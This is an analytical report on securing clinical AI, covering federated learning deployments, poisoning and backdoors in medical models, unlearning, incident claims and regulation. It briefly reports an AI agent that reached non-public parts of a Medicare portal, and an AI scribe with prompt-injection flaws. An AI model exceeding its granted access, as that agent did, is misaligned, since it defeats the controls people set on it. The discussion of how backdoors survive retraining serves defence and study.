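Most published federated learning takes place in simulations. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 papers and found that 25 (3.2%) described real deployments. Other reviews give higher shares. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite one that found real deployments in 10 of 107 studies (9.3%), *Federated learning in cancer imaging* found them in 6 of 68 (8.8%), and *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* gives 13%. The reviews cover different fields and probably define deployment differently.

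These figures don't show how many projects reached routine care, but the share is probably lower still, because a network can train a model across real hospitals without any clinician using it. There is also little evidence on how well federated models perform over time. Only one of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* tested its model on data from a later period.

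Garcia-Dias and colleagues count hospitals that install a platform separately from those that train a model with it. The largest real training run they list is FeTS, which used brain scans from 6,314 cases at 71 sites to train a model to outline a rare cancer. RACOON's software is installed in all 38 German university hospitals, but its published training run used 582 lung scans from six of them. CODA covers over a million patients in Québec, but its demonstration of federated learning was a simulation.

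Smaller projects show some of the practical work involved. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes training between a Dutch and a German institution whose firewalls blocked direct communication. The researchers instead sent the model's parameters through a cloud storage service, which adds another system to secure. In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026), software checked each action against the access rules of a Dutch and a British institution. It blocked forbidden actions before any data left the site and logged them. Neither institution could have taken part without such controls, but controls that work in normal use may still fail against a deliberate attacker.

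Privacy protection is often basic. Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies, 36 relied only on keeping the data local, and seven used differential privacy. Pitsik and colleagues list unvalidated privacy mechanisms among the remaining barriers to real deployment.

Garcia-Dias and colleagues timed a training run split between computers in Britain and Thailand, using synthetic radiographs. Its 50 rounds took about 11 hours. In a typical round of 746 seconds, the British computer finished in 130 seconds and the Thai one, which had a slower processor, in 738. Coordination took less than 1% of the time, so a faster computer at the slowest site would have saved far more time than a better network.

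The platform also needs upkeep. Garcia-Dias and colleagues, who developed their own platform, judged that four of the eight general federated-learning engines they examined were no longer viable open-source projects. They also cite an August 2026 security advisory about a flaw in a component that several engines use. The flaw could let a compromised coordinator run its own code on a hospital's computers. Hospitals that build on abandoned software may have to fix such flaws themselves or move to another platform.

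### The ECRI and FDA monitoring programme

In November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had a contract with the FDA to develop ways of evaluating devices in real use. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from devices in US hospitals, publish a web-based monitoring tool and test selected devices itself, according to details it gave in December (ECRI, 2026). The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use artificial intelligence, so the programme could fill a large gap. In August, ECRI (2026) noted that no central system tracks how often such tools give wrong or misleading answers in health care.

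The programme has no results yet, and ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027. Its published plans concern performance in general and don't mention attacks. Comparing hospitals could still help expose an attack, for example if a device began to fail at one site but worked normally everywhere else.

There is even less evidence on monitoring for attacks. None of the deployments described here provides a measured false-alarm rate for an attack detector in daily clinical use, or shows that monitoring caught a real attack.

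### Upkeep at each retraining

Retraining produces a new model, so most of the earlier test results no longer apply. The table uses the costs from earlier examples for the ten hospitals' pneumonia detector.

| Defence | What the hospitals must repeat | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The full training run, the search for good settings and tests against current attacks | Nearly three weeks of computing per run instead of two days |
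| Certificates from smoothing | Training with noise and certification of test images | About 31 hours for 1,000 images |
| Certificates from partition aggregation | Training of every model whose group has gained or lost images | Usually all 100 models |
| Data filtering | Filtering of old and new images and review of those flagged | About 67 hours of review if the filter flags 2% of 100,000 images |
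| DP-SGD | Private training, accuracy checks for each patient group and accounting across all releases | More noise, or a weaker guarantee for patients whose data the hospitals use again |
| Monitoring thresholds | Measurement of normal outputs, disagreement and false alarms | Ten days of images to measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within about 0.3 points |

When hospitals retrain a model, they have to filter old images again because some filters use the network's activations, which change when the network does. They set alarm thresholds last because these depend on the finished model, and an alarm set for last year's model may go off constantly or hardly at all. They also have to repeat their tests of how the defences affect one another, and updates to regulated devices may need to follow an approved change plan.

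Retraining every two years instead of every year would roughly halve this work but give drift longer to build up. The hospitals could check accuracy on recent confirmed cases and retrain only when it has fallen by an agreed amount.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. A hospital might want this after discovering poisoned images, or when a patient withdraws consent.

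Unlearning can be exact for a very simple model. In the earlier dosing example, 100 records with an average of 31.4 mg included two false records of 100 mg. Subtracting 200 from the total of 3,140 and dividing by the remaining 98 records gives 30 mg, the same result as retraining without the false records. A neural network stores no such total. Each training step starts from parameters that earlier records helped to set, so a false record also affects what the model learns from later ones.

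Developers can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by planning for it. If they divide the data among 100 separate models, as in partition aggregation, and keep each patient's images together, they need to retrain only one model when a patient withdraws. This helps less after poisoning, because 250 poisoned images spread at random would affect about 92 of the 100 models, and developers would have to retrain almost all of them. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and restart from one saved before training reached the unwanted records.

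Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. For example, developers might increase the model's error on the unwanted records while training it on the remaining ones to preserve accuracy. This can be much faster than retraining, but for deep networks there is generally no proof that the records' influence has gone.

Unlearning is also hard to test. In the earlier membership-inference example, the detector gave a patient's radiograph a 98% probability of pneumonia and the reference models gave it about 80%, so unlearning should lower the detector's probability to about 80%. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the unusual error may reveal that the patient was in the data. Even a correct result can reveal this to someone who has both versions of the detector and sees the probability fall. The developers would therefore have to check each withdrawn patient separately.

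Unlearning is even less reliable against poisoning, because the hospital has to know which records to remove. If it finds 200 of 250 poisoned images and retrains from scratch without them, the remaining 50 may be too few to recreate the backdoor. Approximate unlearning starts from a model that already contains the backdoor, which may still work after the influence of only some poisoned images is removed. Fine-tuning on clean data can also leave a backdoor working.

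If ordinary training takes two days, the ten hospitals would do better to remove the records and retrain fully. They could collect patients' withdrawals and process them together every few months. Unlearning saves much more with large language models because they are expensive to retrain. However, the text they memorise can come from many notes and is especially hard to check.

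## Incident reports, surveys and regulatory requirements

As of December 2026, no hospital, manufacturer or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate attack on a clinical model in routine use. Researchers know about such attacks almost entirely from experiments, and regulators have had to write rules without real cases to learn from.

### The search for a confirmed attack

AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned web page, claims that someone altered an estimated 340 to 400 chest radiographs before they reached a screening model at an NHS trust in the east of England, and that the trust confirmed the attack in May 2026. The page does not name the trust or the vendor. Three web searches, two news searches, and one search each of PubMed and a preprint archive found nothing to support the claim. An official record could still exist, because none of these searches directly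 covered AI incident databases or the device reports held by the FDA and its British counterpart, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

The account also seems inconsistent. It describes alterations designed to make the model confidently report healthy lungs, but says the vendor noticed them because scores that normally lie near 0 or 1 had drifted towards the middle. A partly failed attack could explain both, though the page doesn't mention one. The story may still be true, since a trust could have good reasons to stay anonymous during an investigation. A statement from the trust or the MHRA would settle the matter, as would the full report that, according to the page, the trust will publish. Until one of these appears, the claim shouldn't count as a confirmed attack.

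The more likely an attack is to become public, the more strongly the lack of confirmed cases suggests that attacks are rare. Suppose each attack had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of being noticed and reported. The chance of hearing about none would be 60% (0.95¹⁰) if there had been ten attacks and 0.6% if there had been 100. The calculation shows why the lack of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence against frequent attacks but poor evidence against a handful.

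Reports of device failures may also contain attacks that nobody recognised. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of reports to the FDA in which over 80% of events involving devices that use machine learning came from problems in acquiring data, such as missing or wrong readings. A hospital that received deliberately altered data would probably file the same kind of report, because it would see the wrong reading but not who caused it.

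### Incidents of other kinds

Counting the entries in an incident database would not give a reliable answer either, because these databases differ widely in what they include, and cases that involve AI are hard to find in general databases of cyber-attacks. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories. OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026) labels a study of membership inference an "incident" with realised harm because the researchers' attacks worked, so a count of the monitor's incidents would include some laboratory experiments. OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025) labels a set of warnings about language models a "hazard", the monitor's term for harm that could plausibly happen.

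Some real incidents involved AI but no attack on a clinical model. In the best known, the Australian Medicare case of June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), the Australian government says it knows of no personal medical records that the agent reached and has no evidence of a wider compromise. Because the agent was the intruder and did not target a clinical model, adversarial training, poisoning filters and differential privacy would have made no difference.

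*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a smaller case from Ontario. In 2024, an automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation and transcribed their discussion of seven patients. It then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Bettelheim reports that one remedy is to give an agent credentials for a single task and a limited time. This addresses both cases better than any change to a model would.

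A headline can also make ordinary misuse of data look like a problem with a model. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine began an investigation after learning on 6 September that radiology researchers had used patients' information improperly. This was a failure to control who uses records. Such a failure would matter to the ten hospitals in the pneumonia example, but testing their finished detector would not reveal it.

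Security researchers have found weaknesses in clinical products before any known attacker did. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that in autumn 2025 its researchers took two hours to find a series of flaws in a widely used AI scribe, software that writes up consultations. The flaws included prompt injection and could have exposed login details and data from health care systems. HiddenLayer sells protection against such flaws, and its report isn't evidence that anyone has exploited them.

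An experiment with fake X-rays gives some idea of how often staff would notice tampering. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a test in which 17 radiologists from six countries read 264 images, half of them generated by AI. Without a warning, only 41% of the radiologists spotted the fakes. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real images from fakes 75% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. These fakes were generated from scratch, and the much smaller changes in an adversarial input would be harder to see. A reporting system that relies on radiologists to notice and report such attacks would therefore miss most of them.

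### The eight scenarios of Abtahi and colleagues

Abtahi and colleagues had no confirmed cases to study, so they constructed eight scenarios of poisoning in health care, drawing on 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025. They state that none is a documented incident. Each scenario has a confidence rating, and none is rated "high", which would mean that studies relevant to health care directly support it. "Medium" means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and "low" means that the researchers extrapolated with significant uncertainty.

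| System affected | Confidence | Estimated time to detection | Main defence proposed | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Medium | 6–12 months | Input checks and spectral signatures | High |
| Language model that advises clinicians | Medium | 6–12 months | Audit of fine-tuning data | High |
| Agent that schedules operating rooms | Medium | 3–6 months | Audit of the score it learns to maximise | High |
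| Federated pathology classifier | Medium | Over a year | Robust aggregation | Critical |
| Models trained on an AI scribe's notes | Low | Over a year, or never | Analysis of patterns over time | High |
| Organ transplant allocation | Low | 3–5 years | Provenance of past records | Critical |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Low | Over a year | Human override | Critical |
| Foundation model bought from a vendor | Medium | Over a year | Provenance of the model | Critical |

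The paper's abstract states that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, but in the paper's table that range applies to only two of the eight scenarios, and five would take longer than a year. Elsewhere the paper gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass validation. All of these figures are expert judgements rather than measured delays, so the differences between them mean little.

These scenarios are still useful for deciding how long to keep evidence. In most of them, a hospital that deletes its logs after six months could not trace the affected patients. Late detection also makes the clean-up longer. In the earlier rollback example, staff needed 80 hours to review 60 days of disputed radiographs. Reviewing a year of them would take nearly 490 hours.

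Some of the proposed defences have weaker support than the table suggests. Abtahi and colleagues make robust aggregation the main protection for federated learning, but also write that it is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They recommend spectral signatures for the pneumonia detector, although the method performed poorly in the larger tests by Abad and colleagues. The priorities seem to be based more on the severity of the harm than on the strength of the evidence, since two of the four "critical" scenarios have low confidence. That is defensible for organ allocation, where an error can kill, but hospitals with limited budgets should be aware that a "critical" rating doesn't mean an attack is likely.

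The paper's general lessons are more convincing. Karolinska Institutet (2026) reports in an interview about the paper that no single technical fix fully solves poisoning and that the aim is to strengthen safeguards before real incidents occur. The paper proposes layers of monitoring, technical defences, governance and safer design. It also argues that building its own model does not make a hospital safe. An insider can corrupt training data there just as easily, the hospital probably has fewer security specialists than a large vendor, and its developers will usually start from somebody else's pretrained network.

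Its most distinctive suggestion is to design systems that produce intermediate measurements software can check. Dynasmile, a program for orthodontists, turns a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements instead of passing the video straight to a network that gives an answer. If poisoning moved a landmark to an anatomically impossible place, simple software could reject it. The check would miss a landmark that was a few millimetres off but still anatomically plausible, and nobody has tested Dynasmile against poisoning. It is also unclear which intermediate measurements would carry all the information in a radiograph for a pneumonia detector.

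Abtahi and colleagues conclude that poisoning will eventually occur in clinical AI. Five scenarios with medium confidence and three with low confidence don't justify that certainty, but they are enough to justify planning for an attack. Planning costs much less than recovering from an attack without a plan.

### Whether privacy law hampers detection

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. To find a coordinated set of false records, a hospital may have to compare records from many patients, sometimes across institutions. In their reading, such comparisons are restricted by HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To investigate, a hospital would then need grounds for suspicion that only an investigation could provide.

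Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge important exceptions. HIPAA lets hospitals use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as approval by a review board, removal of identifiers or a data-use agreement. The GDPR allows processing for legitimate interests and, for health data, certain public-health purposes. The researchers accept that hospitals face practical hurdles rather than "insurmountable legal barriers", and add that their analysis is an interpretation, not legal advice.

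The rest of the claim is mostly about caution. The paper says that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. It cites a 2019 article on privacy and medical data rather than data on what hospitals do, and it gives no example of a privacy law delaying the discovery of an attack.

The same laws require some monitoring. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to review audit logs and access reports regularly, and the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. The GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people, but leaving a suspicious radiograph out of a training set until someone has looked at it is not a decision about the patient's care. The argument is strongest where a hospital would have to treat patients themselves as suspects, as in the scenario about an AI scribe's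 notes, which is one of the three scenarios with low confidence. Refusing someone an appointment because software flags their visits as unusual would raise serious problems under both discrimination and privacy law.

The ten hospitals could do much of the checking without moving any records. Each could run poisoning filters on its own images and share only the number of flagged images for each label and month. If one hospital normally flags 20 images a month and then flags 200, the others would see the jump. Very small counts can help identify individual patients, so the hospitals might report anything under ten as "fewer than ten". Following one patient across several hospitals would need a formal agreement, preferably signed before an incident.

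Secure aggregation can be a harder obstacle than the law to inspecting individual updates, because it prevents the coordinator from seeing them even if every patient and regulator has agreed.

### What surveys and device summaries disclose

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many hospitals or manufacturers test clinical models against altered inputs, poisoning or membership inference. The closest evidence is in the public summaries that manufacturers write for the FDA.

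Mitra and colleagues reviewed these summaries for devices that use machine learning, with data up to April 2025. For over 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either gave no information on how it assessed security risks or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment, but mentions have become more common in recent summaries. The FDA had authorised 1,016 of these devices by December 2024, so if the same share applies to all of them, about 660 have no adequate assessment on public record.

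A manufacturer may have made an assessment that its summary omits, because summaries are short and companies often keep security details confidential. The researchers also used their own judgement of what was "inadequate", and they were presenting a competing method. But the figure probably understates the gap that matters for model security, because a manufacturer can assess passwords, networks and software updates thoroughly without testing how its model responds to an altered image.

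In earlier work, the same group examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 vulnerable to false data from connected equipment. One device for detecting diabetic eye disease used a camera supplied with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. The researchers based these judgements on known vulnerabilities and did not attack all 15 devices. Their findings still suggest that a manufacturer can secure its own model and remain exposed through another company's camera, glucose meter or heart monitor.

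Many hospitals may not know which models they have. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials in which 72% said that staff deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. It also found that 28% of organisations already use agents in production and another 44% are testing them. Imprivata, which sells access controls, commissioned the survey, so the figures may be too high. But a hospital can't test a tool, log its queries or withdraw it in an emergency if the security team doesn't know about it.

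### American rules

A rule can require a manufacturer to follow a process, such as keeping a list of software components, or to show a result, such as an accuracy of at least 70% under a specified attack. Most American rules on device security mainly require a process.

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of connected devices to provide a list of software components and a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency expects companies to comply, but its recommendations aren't binding in themselves. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) conflates the law with the guidance when it describes the updated guidance as a major shift that requires manufacturers to document software components, manage vulnerabilities and maintain secure development.

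The guidance calls for some evidence, including the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the device. Such a test could show that an outsider can't reach the pneumonia detector's files, but it would not normally show whether the detector resists an altered radiograph that arrives through the proper channel. If a pretrained network turns out to contain a backdoor, hospitals also need to know which products include it. A list of each product's software components can help them find out, but only if it covers pretrained networks as well as conventional software.

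In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on devices that use AI. According to Mitra and colleagues, the threats it lists include poisoning, evasion (misleading a model with adversarial inputs), data leakage, the theft or reconstruction of a model, and bias, overfitting and performance drift caused by an attacker. It addresses the weaknesses of learned models much more directly than the general guidance does. It was still a draft when Mitra and colleagues described it in mid-2025. The FDA issues drafts for comment, not for use, so manufacturers should check for a final version before relying on the wording. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a requirement.

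Manufacturers can cover retraining in a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For the pneumonia detector, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new radiographs as long as the diagnostic AUC stays at or above 0.94.

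Such a plan protects only against the problems it tests for. A retrained detector with a backdoor could have an AUC of 0.95 on ordinary images, pass the plan's tests, and reach every hospital without another review. The manufacturer could add a minimum robust accuracy, a search for backdoors and a patient-level privacy audit to the plan, and would then have to meet those standards at every update. This makes such plans a promising way to obtain evidence about defences. Abtahi and colleagues argue that current FDA guidance concentrates on drift and neglects attackers, and they want regulators to require tests against attacks before and after a device goes on sale.

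### European and British rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and document how they tested it.

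Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for testing devices against attacks. Article 15 indeed sets no attack strength, no minimum score and no rule that the attacker must know the defence. But it does require manufacturers to achieve a result, so holding meetings and keeping records isn't enough to comply. Its practical effect will depend on technical standards and on the organisations that assess devices. Many of the defences that later failed against adaptive attackers would have passed an assessment based on a weak standard attack.

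A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most medical devices with AI belong to the second group. A device in this group counts as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The pneumonia detector would therefore have until August 2028. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or sets prices for health insurance is on the Act's own list, so the duties apply to it from December 2027.

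Models already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so some older detectors could stay outside Article 15 for years. Like the American change control plan, the Act lets a provider describe future changes to a model that keeps learning. If the assessors review those changes at the start, they don't trigger a new assessment. Until 2028, the EU's existing device rules still require manufacturers to manage information security and validate their software, but they don't name poisoning or adversarial inputs.

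Abtahi and colleagues see another opportunity in the European Health Data Space, the EU's new framework for sharing health records. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt detailed measures for it, which could include robust aggregation and security certification for vendors. The evidence on robust aggregation suggests caution about making any single rule compulsory, because the median and Krum can discard contributions from honest hospitals with unusual patients.

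Some clinical software falls outside medical device law. In July 2026, the MHRA (2026) confirmed that Great Britain doesn't regulate AI scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that supports diagnosis or places orders without review is a device. The flaws HiddenLayer found were in a product of this general type. A false sentence in a summary can enter the patient's record and later become training data, even though no device regulator has examined the software that wrote it. NHS England has separate guidance for organisations that adopt scribes.

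### Voluntary guidance

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry group, published an 87-page guide to governing the security of AI. TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reports that the guide recommends a committee of doctors, security staff, lawyers and patient advocates, and continuous monitoring for evasion, poisoning, data leakage and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). The guide also covers purchasing, incident response and the retirement of old tools. A hospital could follow these recommendations and still run a detector that fails under a simple attack, but the committee would at least decide who is responsible for requesting test results.

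NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary, but a hospital can use its shared terms to specify in a contract which attack a vendor must test for and what the attacker is assumed to know. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, by Near and colleagues, are more useful for checking a privacy claim, because they help a buyer ask what ε covers and whether the unit of privacy is an image or a patient.

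| Text | Force | Main demand | Process or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | US law | Component list, plan for flaws, secure development | Process |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Risk assessment and security tests | Both, but the tests mainly cover the software around the model |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | Draft recommendation | Attention to poisoning, evasion and leakage | Some evidence, with no pass mark |
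| Change control plan | Optional; sets the limits for updates once authorised | Tests for each planned update | Evidence, but only for what the plan tests |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, from August 2028 for most AI devices | An appropriate level of resilience to named attacks | Evidence, with no set test or pass mark |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | Voluntary | Governance, monitoring and incident response | Process |
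| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | None; it supplies terms | Neither |

Hospitals can ask vendors for more than any of these texts require. A purchasing contract for the pneumonia detector could require the vendor to report accuracy on clean inputs and under an adaptive attack of 4/255, the highest attack AUC for any patient in a privacy audit, and the same figures after every retraining. A small clinic has little power to insist on these terms, but ten hospitals buying together might have enough.
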